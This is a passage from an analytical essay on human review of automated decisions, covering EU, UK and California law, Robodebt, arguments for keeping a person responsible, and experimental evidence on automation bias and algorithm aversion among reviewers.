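Whether the rules apply therefore depends on when reliance becomes "primary", which the law does not define. An employer could say that a productivity score was only one of several factors. But once it is established before a court or the state's Labor Commissioner that the employer used a system to make the decision, the employer has to prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. This helps the worker, because the employer has the records.

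The standard for corroboration is low. A California Legislature analysis of an earlier version says the reviewer had to conduct "an independent investigation" and compile supporting information. The signed law lets the reviewer use the same data that produced the output. Suppose a warehouse system recommends dismissing a worker because her scanner was idle for three hours. A reviewer could corroborate the decision by finding the three idle hours in the scanner's log. If the scanner was broken, the log would contain the same error as the recommendation. A reviewer who asked the worker's supervisor might find out, but the law mentions witness interviews only as one possible source.

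Enforcement is also limited. The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can bring cases, seeking a civil penalty of $500 per violation and other remedies. Workers cannot sue under the law themselves, as Robin Feldman, a law professor quoted by SmarterArticles, points out. Employers and unions can also agree to waive the law if their contract protects workers from algorithmic management in some other way.

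### The tests applied to four cases

A clerk who clicks approve after ten seconds on each case would get through the 650 fraud flags in under two hours. If she spent half an hour on each, she would need about eight weeks. She has the power to clear a claimant, so she performs what Chiodo and colleagues call an endpoint action, but she acts as if she could only let the system run.

Under the GDPR, the agency would struggle to show that this was more than a token gesture, so a court would probably treat the decisions as solely automated. The same is likely in the UK, where the agency could continue as long as it used no sensitive data and offered the required safeguards. None of these laws sets a minimum time. Ten seconds might be enough to approve a claim that is obviously in order, but it hardly seems enough to decide that someone has committed fraud.

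If an employee in California approved dismissals with a click, without comparing the system's output with anything, her click would not be corroboration. Article 14 of the AI Act would be less useful to the people affected, because the provider may have built a good override button. The dispute would then be about whether her employer gave her the support that Article 26(2) requires.

The legal adviser who examined the Dutch welfare program Avola worried about making clerks justify every override. A clerk in this position can accept a recommendation with one click but has to write a paragraph to reject it. She has the authority to disagree, understands the system and reads each file, so she appears to pass every test in this section.

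The best way to challenge the arrangement in the EU would be to rely on the SCHUFA judgment and show how rarely the clerk overrides the system. A low override rate proves little if the tool is nearly always right. But in the fraud example three flags in four are wrong, so if the clerk rejected only one in a hundred, the agency would find it hard to deny that she was drawing strongly on the tool. Courts may not have accepted that argument for a clerk inside the same organisation, since the SCHUFA judgment was about a score from an outside company.

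Under SB 947, the required paragraph would make no difference by itself. A reviewer who found the output misleading would still have to reject it, and the employer could not use it. But she might not admit to finding it misleading, knowing she would have to defend that judgment in writing.

In the EU, the SCHUFA ruling covers a bank that follows a credit agency's score. If the bank almost always refuses people with low scores, the agency has made an automated decision and needs an exception under Article 22 of the GDPR, even if there is a loan officer at the bank. Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, the agency will probably also have duties as the provider of the system, and the bank as its deployer.

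British courts do not have to follow the judgment, because it came after the UK had left the EU, but they may take it into account. The UK's definition might lead to a similar result, since a court has to consider how far the bank's decision relied on profiling. The bank, rather than the credit agency, would then have made the solely automated decision. That would help an applicant who wants a person to reconsider her loan more than one who wants to know how the credit agency calculated her score.

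If a person reviews a case only after an appeal, the software still made the original decision alone. Under the GDPR, the organisation needs one of the three exceptions and may have to offer the review as a safeguard. In the UK, this arrangement is generally lawful if people learn about the decision and can get a proper review. In California, an employer that let software dismiss workers and considered their complaints afterwards would be relying solely on the system, which the new law forbids.

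Robodebt worked in much this way for recipients who did not reply to the first letter. A European version would have needed a law authorising the automated decision. But the version the department ran with staff in 2015 would have been harder to challenge under Article 22, because an officer who reads a file carefully and then applies an unlawful rule is still meaningfully involved in the decision.

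## Arguments for keeping a person responsible

A clerk who approves 650 fraud flags in two hours may fail the legal tests of involvement, but her agency could still have reasons to keep her, such as being able to name an employee who made the decision if a claimant complains. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) argues that policymakers who require a human in the loop rarely explain what they want that person to do. Without knowing what the clerk is supposed to do, nobody can judge whether she does it well.

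### Nine roles

Crootof, Kaminski and Price, who are law professors, list nine roles that a human in the loop might have.

| Role | What the person does | Example in a benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fixes errors and bias, allows for unusual circumstances | She finds that an employer reported the wrong year |
| Resilience | Takes over or stops the system in an emergency | She halts the software when it flags everyone in one town |
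| Justificatory | Gives reasons for the decision | She tells a claimant why the payments stopped |
| Dignitary | Shows respect for the affected person | She meets the claimant and listens |
| Accountability | Bears legal liability or moral blame | She signs the decision and faces discipline if it is wrong |
| Stand-in | Shows that somebody has done something about the risks | The minister tells parliament that a person checks every flag |
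| Friction | Slows the system down | The agency can stop only as many payments as she can approve |
| "Warm body" | Keeps a job | Her union has secured her position |
| Interface | Links the system to the people who use it | She helps a claimant with the online form |

The clerk with the 650 flags fills several of these roles. She keeps her job, slows the software a little, lets the minister reassure parliament and can take the blame, but she corrects almost nothing. A colleague who telephones claimants, listens patiently and explains the decisions shows them some respect, but the errors remain if she has no power to change anything. An investigator in a back office might correct errors very well, clearing most of the honest claimants, but never give any of them a hearing.

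The roles can also conflict. As Crootof and colleagues point out, a rule that protects doctors' jobs is bad for patients if the doctors make more mistakes than the software would alone. A regulator might sometimes accept less accurate decisions in exchange for something else, such as a hearing, but should do so knowingly.

Most moral arguments for human oversight are based on the need to correct errors, do justice to the individual case, respect the affected person, or have someone who can answer for the decision.

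### Correcting errors

The argument from correction is about accuracy:

1. Software makes mistakes.
2. People can recognise some of these mistakes, because they understand circumstances that the software does not take into account.
3. A reviewer with the power to change a decision will correct the mistakes she recognises.
4. Adding a reviewer therefore reduces the number of wrong decisions.

The conclusion does not follow, because a reviewer can also overturn decisions that were right. Suppose the software is wrong in a share *e* of cases. The reviewer overturns a share *c* of its wrong outputs and a share *w* of its right ones. After her review, the share of wrong decisions is

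*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

She improves on the software only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*w*, which means that she removes more errors than she adds.

Suppose a reviewer overturns 60% of wrong outputs and 5% of right ones. Of the 650 fraud flags in the earlier example, 490 were wrong. She would clear 294 honest claimants and let 8 fraudulent ones go, reducing the errors from 490 to 204. If she reviews 1,000 outputs from a better system with the same skill, and only 50 are wrong, she corrects 30 of them but wrongly overturns about 48 right ones, so errors rise from 50 to about 68. To break even with the better system, she would have to be 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong output as a right one.

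The argument is therefore strongest for bad software, because almost any reviewer would look useful beside it, but an agency should probably repair or stop using such software anyway. Crootof and colleagues mention a fraud-detection system in Michigan whose accusations were wrong 93% of the time when no person was involved and 44% when one was.

Supporters can reply that a reviewer does not have to be more accurate than the software overall if she has information the software lacks. She can add little by rereading the same file, but a call to the employer might settle the matter. Her errors also need to differ from the software's. At a July 2025 workshop described in AlgoSoc's *Interactive workshop* (2025), participants discussed one decision system from health care and one from welfare, and observed that both seemed to reinforce the biases of the people who were supposed to check them. The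 participants discussed case studies and did not measure this effect, but a caseworker who already believes that people with irregular pay tend to cheat is unlikely to object when the software flags them.

The formula also gives all errors equal weight. An agency might reasonably decide that accusing an honest person is worse than missing a fraud, and a cautious reviewer could then be worth having even if she raised the total number of errors. Experiments and field studies have tested whether real reviewers catch enough mistakes to justify their role, and many of the results have been discouraging.

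### Judging each case on its merits

A different argument accepts that software may be more accurate on average and objects to how it reaches its decisions:

1. Justice requires that whoever decides a case considers it on its own merits.
2. A model treats a person according to how she resembles people in past cases.
3. Her case may contain something important that no past case contained and no designer foresaw.
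4. Only a person can recognise this and judge how much it should count.

Binns (2022) argues in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* that only human judgement can meaningfully serve individual justice, the ideal of assessing each case without comparing it to previous cases or generalising from them.

Crootof and colleagues give a medical example. A program that estimates the risk of a treatment may assume that doctors can give the patient blood if needed. That is sensible for most patients, but not for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions. A doctor who knows the patient can allow for that. The designers could add a question about transfusions, but the next patient might be unusual in some other way.

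Solove and Matsumi (2024) add that automated decisions often rely too heavily on what can be expressed in numbers, and that this changes what is being decided. For example, a housing office that sets out to identify who most needs a home may end up only checking which applicants score above 60 points.

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) doubts that people and software differ as much as this argument requires. Like software, an experienced caseworker generalises from claimants she has met, and designers can give a model a lot of information about one individual. Unusual facts also often make no legal difference. If the speed limit is 50, a driver who was doing 70 has broken it, whatever his reasons. A human reviewer can add something only if the law leaves room for judgement.

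The discretion that lets an official make an allowance for someone also lets in inconsistency and prejudice. Huq's example is sentencing in US federal courts. Judges had to follow guidelines that worked much like a simple algorithm until 2005, when the Supreme Court ruled that the guidelines were no longer binding. Differences between judges then grew sharply. One study found that they doubled, so a defendant who got a harsh judge could spend six more months in prison. Some studies also found wider racial gaps. Huq accepts that the judges may have been responding to real differences between defendants that the guidelines ignored, but he doubts it.

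The best reply is to allow discretion only where the argument supports it. Individual justice is a reason for a judge to depart from a guideline when she learns something it leaves out, such as that the defendant is the only carer of a disabled child, but not a reason to be harsher than the judge in the next courtroom. Courts and agencies could require officials to name the fact that led them to depart from a guideline, and then compare how different officials treat similar facts. A prejudiced official could still find a convenient fact, but a pattern of prejudice would be easier to see.

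Huq concedes that machines are unsuitable for decisions with an ethical component, now and for the foreseeable future, which supports keeping a person responsible for them. Whether a claimant's bereavement excuses a late application is partly such a decision, since past cases can show how officials have treated bereaved people but not how they should have.

His other concession is about evidence. Adapting an example from the philosopher Martin Smith, he imagines a laptop whose screen is blue nine-tenths of the time. A friend who walks past and sees a blue screen reasonably believes it is blue, and her evidence depends on the facts because she would have seen something else if the screen had been red. The owner, who is out of the room and knows only the nine-tenths figure, also reasonably believes the screen is blue, but would believe this even if it were red.

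A fraud score based on a claimant's age and address is like the nine-tenths figure, since it would be the same whether or not she cheated. If an agency punished people for high scores, they would have no reason to be honest, because honesty would not lower their scores. Huq concedes this problem but thinks it is minor, because governments mostly use machine learning for predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and statistics about groups are a proper basis for those. But an accusation of fraud is about the past, and so was every debt raised under Robodebt, so the problem matters more in welfare than he suggests. Still, it is a stronger argument for investigating what the claimant did than for having a person investigate, since software could in principle examine her payslips too.

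### A hearing by someone who understands

The argument from dignity does not depend on whether a person would decide any better:

1. An institution that makes a serious decision about someone must treat her as a person, and not as a set of data.
2. This includes giving her a hearing before someone who can understand what the decision would do to her.
3. Software cannot understand this, however accurate it is.
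4. So a person must hear her and make the decision.

According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal in which legal scholars discuss recent work, this understanding means that the decision-maker should be able to feel what a prison stay, a lost benefit or the shame of liability would be like. The review also argues that whoever hears the case must decide it, a principle from the US Supreme Court's ruling in *Morgan v. United States*. It would not be enough for an official to take notes on a claimant's story and type them into a program.

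*Just Strict Liability* similarly argues that, in relationships generally, it is wrong to use things that cannot care to do work that calls for care, even if doing so is efficient and carries little risk. On this view, people who do this treat the person affected as unworthy of human attention.

Crootof and colleagues separate a strong version of the dignity argument from a weaker one that they find more palatable. In the strong version, a person's presence in itself makes a decision more humane. In the weaker version, the person matters because of what they make possible, such as letting the claimant explain her circumstances or challenge the result. A sympathetic listener who cannot change the decision is therefore not enough under the weaker version.

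Huq's article is probably the most thorough argument against a right to a human decision. He starts with a case that seems to support the right. Catherine Taylor of Arkansas was refused federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into the result. Huq accepts that the case is troubling but denies that it justifies a general right.

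Huq answers the dignity argument by saying that hearings can be humiliating too. In a busy welfare office or criminal court, a person may have to expose her failings to a powerful stranger who ranks her within minutes or dislikes her. She might find an impersonal system easier to bear. Huq points out that users of Woebot, a therapy chatbot, said it was easier to talk to because they did not feel judged. He also thinks criminal procedure can baffle a defendant as much as an algorithm can, so she may not understand a decision just because a human made it.

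Huq uses the case of Catherine Taylor to argue that appeals can introduce errors as well as correct them. A reviewer who hears her appeal will also hear from people the system rightly refused, whom he calls the Elizabeth Taylors, and some of them will persuade the reviewer. Some people with a good case will not appeal, because money, education and social class affect who does. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, a version of the argument for general readers, gives the example of wealthy parents who appeal against low grades that their children deserved. If teachers give in, the appeals produce more wrong grades than they correct.

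Huq concludes that the machine's mistake about Taylor does not by itself show that anyone wronged her. Criminal courts convict on proof beyond reasonable doubt, and so accept that they will sometimes convict innocent people. Whether Taylor was wronged depends on whether the system that judged her was a good one. He therefore suggests replacing the right to a human decision with a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision". At a minimum, the system must not rely on flawed training data and must meet its industry's usual performance standards. It should also satisfy due process, privacy and equality, though he leaves those requirements for later work. Officials and courts would enforce the right mainly by testing and auditing whole systems.

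He presents the proposal as tentative and limits it to decisions that machines can plausibly make, which are those that agencies make in large numbers and have enough past data to predict well. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* supports his conclusion and suggests that people should insist on better decisions, whether humans or machines make them.

Huq is right that a review process can add errors, and that a person who treats claimants with contempt does nothing for their dignity. His comparison with criminal trials is less convincing. Courts accept some wrongful convictions because they cannot tell which ones are wrong. That does not justify a court, or a housing office, ignoring someone who has proof that it made a mistake about her. Taylor had such proof, or could easily have obtained it, and even a well-calibrated system would have left her without help for no good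 reason if it gave her no way to present it.

Huq also underestimates how much institutions learn from individual complaints. An auditor can test whether a system performs as its designers intended, but first needs some idea of what might be wrong with it. The income averaging in Robodebt worked as planned, and the tribunal learned of the legal error only from recipients who disputed their own debts. Huq does mention that individual reviews may help detect wider problems, so he could accept some reviews on this ground.

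A right to a well-calibrated decision would also be hard for a claimant to use. She can use her payslips to show that an agency got her income wrong, but to show that it violated this right, she would need the system's error rates. The agency may keep those secret or, like the Dutch city that used Avola, may never have measured them.

Huq's argument depends on machines that are better than the officials they replace, and he says that many of the tools governments were using in 2020 were highly flawed. Solove and Matsumi think that officials' faults do not by themselves justify handing decisions about people to machines, since such decisions involve moral and emotional considerations that algorithms may never be able to handle. They also believe that people often review algorithms badly, so their view doesn't simply come from having more faith in officials than Huq does.

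### Answering for the decision

A person whom a decision has harmed usually wants more than a corrected file. She wants somebody to explain what happened and, if someone was at fault, to admit it. This suggests another argument for a human decision-maker:

1. Somebody must be able to explain a harmful decision and accept blame for it if they were at fault.
2. Software cannot accept blame.
3. People deserve blame only for what they knew about and could control.
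4. So a person who understands and controls each decision must stand behind it.

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn from experience create what he called a responsibility gap. Neither the maker nor the operator can fully predict what such a machine will do after it leaves the factory. If it harms someone, there may be nobody who knew enough and had enough control to deserve the blame.

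The responsibility gap is narrower than it first appears. There was none in Robodebt, where officials had written the rule and government lawyers had warned that it might be unlawful. Even with a learning system, the managers who put it into use knew that they could not predict all its outputs, and they can answer for taking that risk with other people's income. The law can also require an agency to pay compensation without proof that any individual was at fault. That would help the claimant financially but would not explain the decision.

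Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) tried to close the gap by proposing two conditions for meaningful human control over a machine. The tracking condition requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant facts of the situation and to the moral reasons that matter to the people who design and use it. The tracing condition requires that an outcome can be traced to at least one person involved in designing or using the system who understands what it can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for its effects.

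Robodebt failed the tracking condition because it used averages instead of the fortnightly earnings that mattered in law. An official who understood the averaging and accepted responsibility for its results could have met the tracing condition without approving any debts. Meaningful human control in this sense is therefore different from having a human in the loop. A manager may have it without seeing individual files, while a clerk's ten-second check of every file may not be enough.

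This weakens the last step of the argument, since somebody can answer for a system without deciding every case. It also raises the question of whether the person who can explain a decision is the one to blame for it. Chiodo and colleagues see an unavoidable trade-off between making a decision easy to explain and making clear who is responsible for it. The involved interaction they prefer makes a decision easier to explain but blurs responsibility for it. A person who only approves the final output is easy to identify as responsible but may not know how the software arrived at it.

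### The moral crumple zone

An agency that needs someone to blame may choose the person who is easiest to identify. In a car, the crumple zone is the part that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this to a person who takes the blame for an automated system although she had little control over what it did. By taking the blame, she protects the system and the people who built, bought or managed it.

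One of Elish's cases is the accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania where a reactor partly melted down in 1979. The operators took steps that uncovered the reactor's core, which would not have melted otherwise. As Crootof and colleagues explain, however, the operators were responding to a mechanical failure, and their instruments indicated that an open valve was closed. No instrument showed whether water covered the core. The operators had also not been properly trained for this kind of emergency. Anyone who looked only at the last human action before the meltdown would have blamed the operators and left the control room unchanged.

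Crootof and colleagues describe a more recent case in the US Navy. In August 2017 the destroyer USS *John McCain* collided with another ship, and ten sailors died. Its new navigation system had been making errors, so the captain had switched it to manual mode. He did not know that this removed several safeguards and let steering control pass between stations without the crew noticing. The screen showed which station was steering, but in letters so small that neither helmsman realised what had happened. The Navy charged the captain with homicide. Nobody responsible for developing or introducing the system is known to have faced consequences, and the Navy later spent almost half a billion dollars on a modified version for its other destroyers.

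A person in a moral crumple zone may still be partly at fault. MIT Technology Review compares the crash of Uber's self-driving test car to another of Elish's cases, the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. The employee in the Uber car could have watched the road. But Uber had given her a task that people do badly, staying alert while a machine does nearly all the driving, and its software warned her too late. Prosecutors charged her but not the company.

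Ordinary people seem to divide blame in a similar way. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad and colleagues asked people about hypothetical crashes in which a car controlled jointly by a human and a machine killed a pedestrian. When only one of the two had made a mistake, participants blamed that one more. When both had, they blamed the human more than the machine. A caseworker who confirms a false fraud flag is in much the same position as the human in the second case, because the software made an error and she failed to correct it. However, people might judge mistakes in a benefits office differently from those in a fatal crash.

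A serious objection to the argument from answerability is that an agency could satisfy a demand for a responsible person by appointing someone who has no real control, and would then have less reason to improve its software. Green argues that requirements for human oversight let agencies and the companies that supply them avoid accountability in this way. *Humans in the Loop* notes that American judges regularly hold the human operator liable for accidents with robots, rather than looking to the machine or to the people who made earlier decisions about it.

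*Humans Outside the Loop* proposes moving liability from the people in the loop to the people outside it, whose choices determine how safe an AI product is. This fits the principle that people should have control before they are blamed. But it would go too far if it excused every reviewer, since some have real control. According to Crootof and colleagues, a person might fairly be held responsible if she has the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. A caseworker who has all of these and ignores a payslip in the file should answer for that. A manager who gives caseworkers ten seconds per file should answer for the result, as should a supplier that concealed how often its tool was wrong.

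### A machine that makes half as many mistakes

Suppose a housing office decides 10,000 applications a year. Its best official would get 400 of them wrong. A machine would get only 200 wrong, but it would have no way to consider an objection or anything else the applicant said after the decision.

The argument from correction is not a reason for the office to have the official check every decision if she only rereads the file. There are so few errors that she would have to be 49 times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one just to correct as many errors as she introduced. The argument is a reason to let her hear applicants who have new information, because the machine cannot use that information.

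Individual justice depends partly on who the 200 people are. If the machine's errors fall at random, an applicant who suffers one this year will probably be fine next year. If it makes a mistake whenever an applicant has two part-time jobs, the same people will lose every time they apply. The official's error rate of 4% is an average over all applications, and she may well do better than the machine on the unusual ones. The office could send those to her even though she makes more mistakes overall.

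According to the strong version of the dignity argument, using the machine wrongs all 10,000 applicants, including the 9,800 whose applications it decides correctly. The office would have to let the official decide everything and accept 200 more wrong decisions a year, some of which would leave people without a home. It would be difficult to explain to those people that the office had done this out of respect for them. The strong version is easier to defend for decisions such as imprisonment, where many people would feel that a human being should at least have to face the person being sent away. The weaker version requires only that applicants can put their case to somebody with the power to change the result. A chatbot that could revise a decision in response to an objection might partly meet this requirement, but it would not satisfy anyone who holds the strong version.

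The head of the office can answer for choosing the machine by pointing out that it halves the number of mistakes, but that will not satisfy an applicant who asks why she was refused. Somebody has to look in the applicant's file for a reason that the law recognises, and reverse the decision if there is none.

All of these considerations, except the strong version of the dignity argument, allow the machine to decide first as long as an official with real authority hears objections afterwards. Huq's warning about appeals still applies. Suppose 1,000 applicants object, of whom 150 got a wrong decision. The official accepts 80% of the justified objections, which corrects 120 errors, and wrongly accepts 10% of the other 850, which creates 85 new ones. The office ends the year with 165 wrong decisions, compared with 200 for the machine alone and 400 for the official alone.

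If she wrongly accepts 20% of the unjustified objections, the total number of wrong decisions rises to 250, which is still far fewer than if she had decided everything herself, but more than if the machine had decided alone. She and the machine together make as many wrong decisions as the machine alone when she wrongly accepts about 14%. Above that rate, the office makes more wrong decisions in order to give applicants a hearing and an explanation, and it has to decide how many more it is willing to accept.

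## Why reviewers accept wrong advice and reject right advice

Experiments suggest that people often accept wrong advice and reject right advice within the same session. Most of a good system's recommendations are right, so a reviewer has far more chances to spoil a right decision than to fix a wrong one.

### The break-even rate

Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 900 are right. A reviewer corrects half of the 100 errors but wrongly overrides 6% of the right recommendations. She fixes 50 decisions and makes 54 right ones wrong, so her review reduces the number of right decisions from 900 to 896.

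In the previous section's terms, where *e* is the system's error rate, *c* the share of errors the reviewer corrects and *w* the share of right recommendations she overrides, she breaks even when

*w* = *c* × *e* / (1 − *e*)

The break-even rate of wrong overrides is therefore the share of errors she catches times the system's error rate, divided by its accuracy. In this example it is 0.5 × 0.1 / 0.9, or 5.6%. The table gives the rate for other systems, assuming she catches half of their errors.

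| System's accuracy | Errors in 1,000 | Errors she corrects | Break-even rate of wrong overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 250 | 125 | 16.7% |
| 90% | 100 | 50 | 5.6% |
| 95% | 50 | 25 | 2.6% |
| 98% | 20 | 10 | 1.0% |

If the reviewer still overrode 6% of the right recommendations from the system that is 98% accurate, she would fix 10 decisions and spoil about 59, and accuracy would fall to 93%. She would presumably override less often once she knew how good the system was, but she would then probably catch fewer errors too.

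In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people judged used-car prices with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. They overrode 39% of its wrong advice, so they would have broken even by overriding 13% of its right advice, but they overrode 28%. Over 1,000 decisions, that amounts to correcting 97 wrong answers and spoiling 208 right ones.

The answer changes when one kind of error is worse than the other. Suppose all 1,000 recommendations are to stop somebody's benefit, and the agency considers cutting off an eligible person four times as bad as continuing to pay an ineligible one. The break-even rate is then four times as high, at 22%, and the reviewer who wrongly overrides 6% is clearly worth having. Now suppose a hospital's software recommends urgent tests for 1,000 patients. If the hospital considers cancelling a necessary test, which may lead to a patient's death, four times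 as bad as spending money on an unnecessary one, the break-even rate falls to 1.4%, and the same reviewer does a lot of harm.

### Automation bias

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that automation bias leads to errors of commission, when people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, when they miss a problem that the system did not flag. A caseworker who confirms a false fraud flag despite a payslip in the file makes an error of commission. If the software is also meant to mark vulnerable claimants, and she cuts off a man's benefits because she saw no mark, despite a hospital letter in his file, she makes an error of omission. An agency that has its staff review only flagged cases can expect many such omissions, since nobody opens the other files.

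A reviewer can follow a system's advice without being biased. If a tool is right nine times in ten and she has no information beyond what it uses, she should accept its output, which means she will also accept its errors. To separate automation bias from this reasonable reliance, researchers can ask people for their own judgement, show them the advice, and count how often they switch from a right answer to a wrong one. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), which examines automation bias in pathology, traces this measure to a 2012 review of the research.

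According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people follow wrong advice because they overlook signs of an error or because they believe the system's judgement is better than their own. In a randomised experiment the report describes, 2,784 people checked an AI's suggested labels for data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work or if they had a favourable view of AI. A clerk who has to justify every override in writing faces that kind of extra work.

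Some groups are less likely to follow wrong advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with members of the public on identification tasks. When the task was easy and the AI's advice was wrong, an estimated 8.3% of cadets followed it, compared with 18.2% of the public. People's background in AI was not clearly related to their errors. The comparison cannot show whether the academy trains people to be careful or admits people who already are.

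Both figures are far below the 52% of wrong recommendations that school pupils adopted when solving maths puzzles with ChatGPT. The experiments differ in many ways, but people can spot wrong advice on an easy task and often can't on a hard one. Many automated decisions are more like the maths puzzles. For example, nobody can tell from a borrower's file whether they will repay.

Time pressure is another plausible cause, but *Stuck on Suggestions* describes the evidence for it as mixed. Researchers have found automation bias even in people who had only one task, so giving reviewers more time may not be enough to prevent it.

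### Rare errors and lost practice

A caseworker who reviews ten files a day from a system that is 98% accurate will see about one wrong recommendation a week. If she spends half an hour checking each file, she does 25 hours of checking for every error. Nearly every check confirms the recommendation, so even a conscientious person will be tempted to check less.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. She pointed out that even a motivated person cannot spend more than about half an hour paying attention to a display on which very little happens. Yet engineers who automated a process because they thought people were unreliable then asked a person to watch the automation and take over when it failed.

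*AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes research that found a similar effect with AI. People came to rely more on systems that gave them direct answers than on systems that helped them deliberate. When the system later made mistakes, the people who had come to rely on it were worse at noticing even obvious ones. A record of good advice is a sound reason to trust a system, but it also leaves people less prepared for its mistakes.

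Bainbridge also argued that automation removes the practice a person needs to take over. Operators who had once run a plant by hand could supervise its automatic controls because they remembered how the plant behaved. She warned that the next generation would lack that experience and would also face the hardest cases, since the automation would handle the routine ones.

The same could happen in a benefits agency. A caseworker who has assessed claims by hand for ten years knows what a fruit picker's payslips look like and is unlikely to be surprised by three months without income. Her successor, who has only ever confirmed or rejected scores, may have authority, time and a good understanding of AI, but no independent idea of what the answer should be. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) similarly argues that hospitals should maintain their pathologists' skill at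 reading tissue samples for signs of disease, even if AI can handle the volume, because nobody without that skill can meaningfully oversee the AI.

Reviewers' job gets harder as automated systems improve. With fewer errors to correct, it takes fewer wrong overrides to cancel out the benefit of the right ones. Reviewers also see fewer errors to learn from and decide fewer cases themselves. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may require the greatest investment in training people.

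### Starting from the system's number

People who see a number before making an estimate tend to stay close to it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. A caseworker who sees a fraud score of 73% before she reads the file may decide the score is too high and settle on 60%, when she might have said 20% without seeing it.

Some software has no step where reviewers enter their own estimate. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes RisCanvi, which estimates how likely prisoners in Catalonia are to reoffend. Its users see the system's assessment and press one button to confirm it or another to change it. According to the study, the assessment may act as an anchor, and in real use people agree with it 96.8% of the time.

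*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) tested what people do when they can adjust a number that is already filled in. In autumn 2021, 292 people in Switzerland, mostly students, were asked to predict how American pupils had ranked in a national maths test. Participants read nine facts about each pupil, such as family background and favourite subject. They could choose a recommendation from a statistical model or from another person, knowing that both were equally accurate on average. Some had to submit the recommendation as it stood, while others could change it first.

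People who had to submit the model's recommendation unchanged chose the model over the other person 66% of the time. Being able to adjust the recommendation raised this share by 7 percentage points. It also made people more confident in their predictions, but the predictions were slightly worse, missing the pupil's true rank by an average of 18.0 percentile points, compared with 17.4 when nobody could adjust the recommendation.

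These participants changed 63% of the recommendations, so they were not rubber-stamping them. But the average change, including the cases they left alone, was only 6.9 points. When they did make a change, they adjusted the model's recommendations less than the other person's, although the two sets of recommendations were nearly identical. They also changed the worst quarter of recommendations slightly less often than the rest (60% against 64%) and by less (9.6 points against 11.3). Sele and Chugunova conclude that people fail as an "emergency brake".

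That conclusion is too harsh on the participants. They saw the same facts as the model, so they could not tell which recommendations were badly wrong. If a pupil from a poor family who had no plans for university came top in the test, those facts would have led both the participant and the model to underestimate the pupil's score. The experiment shows that people cannot correct large errors without better information, but it gives little evidence about whether they would correct them if they had that information.

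### Algorithm aversion

Other reviewers reject advice that is better than their own judgement. In 2015, as Sele and Chugunova recount, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes avoided using it, while those who had not seen its results were indifferent to it or preferred it. The researchers suggested that people forgive mistakes in other people that they do not forgive in an algorithm.

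Later experiments found that many people like algorithms. In one, 88% preferred an algorithm's advice to another person's. These results are easier to reconcile with earlier ones if we consider what the algorithm is compared with. People may well prefer a model's advice to a stranger's and still prefer their own judgement to both, because they tend to give it more weight than anyone's advice. A caseworker usually has to choose between the system's judgement and her own.

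Professional experience can make this worse. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors and 48 online volunteers to judge whether a tutor had praised a pupil effectively, for example by praising effort rather than talent. GPT-4, released in 2023, gave them advice that was right 80% of the time.

| | Tutors | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers without AI | 69.6% | 71.4% |
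| Right answers with the AI's verdict | 70.3% | 74.2% |
| Wrong answers when the AI's verdict was right | 20.6% | 13.4% |
| Wrong answers when the AI's verdict was wrong | 66.0% | 75.5% |

The tutors rejected more of the AI's advice than the volunteers did, whether it was good or bad. Since most of the advice was good, the volunteers gained more from it. Chen and colleagues describe this as under-reliance by experts. But the tutors were no better than the volunteers without AI, so they may have had more confidence than skill at this task. They were also much younger, with an average age of 22 against 39, which could explain some of the difference. Neither group reached the 80% it would have scored by accepting every verdict.

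Without any AI, 52% of the tutors' answers and 54% of the volunteers' answers to the same sort of questions were wrong, so these questions were hard for everybody. The bad advice probably caused only the errors above those rates, about 14 percentage points for the tutors and 22 for the volunteers.

### Advice and the reviewer's own preferences

A reviewer may also judge advice by whether she likes the result. If a hiring tool recommends a man and she prefers to hire men, she has no reason to look for a mistake. If it recommends a woman, she may decide that the woman's interview was worse than she first thought and reject the advice. Human oversight would then do little to prevent discrimination, because the reviewer would accept unfair advice that suited her and override fair advice that did not.

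The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this with people who make such decisions for a living. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany add up numbers for five minutes and decide how much of a loan to pay back. They then trained AI models to predict who had done well. A "generic" version used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent. A "fair" version ignored both.

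In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, either to hire for the adding task or to lend to. Their pay depended on how the applicants they chose had performed. About a third worked without AI, a third used the fair version and a third used the generic version. The researchers told those with AI which version they had, and warned those with the generic version that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

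The professionals followed both versions equally often, so the warning made no apparent difference. They did not follow either version much. Even when the AI rated one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, little better than chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

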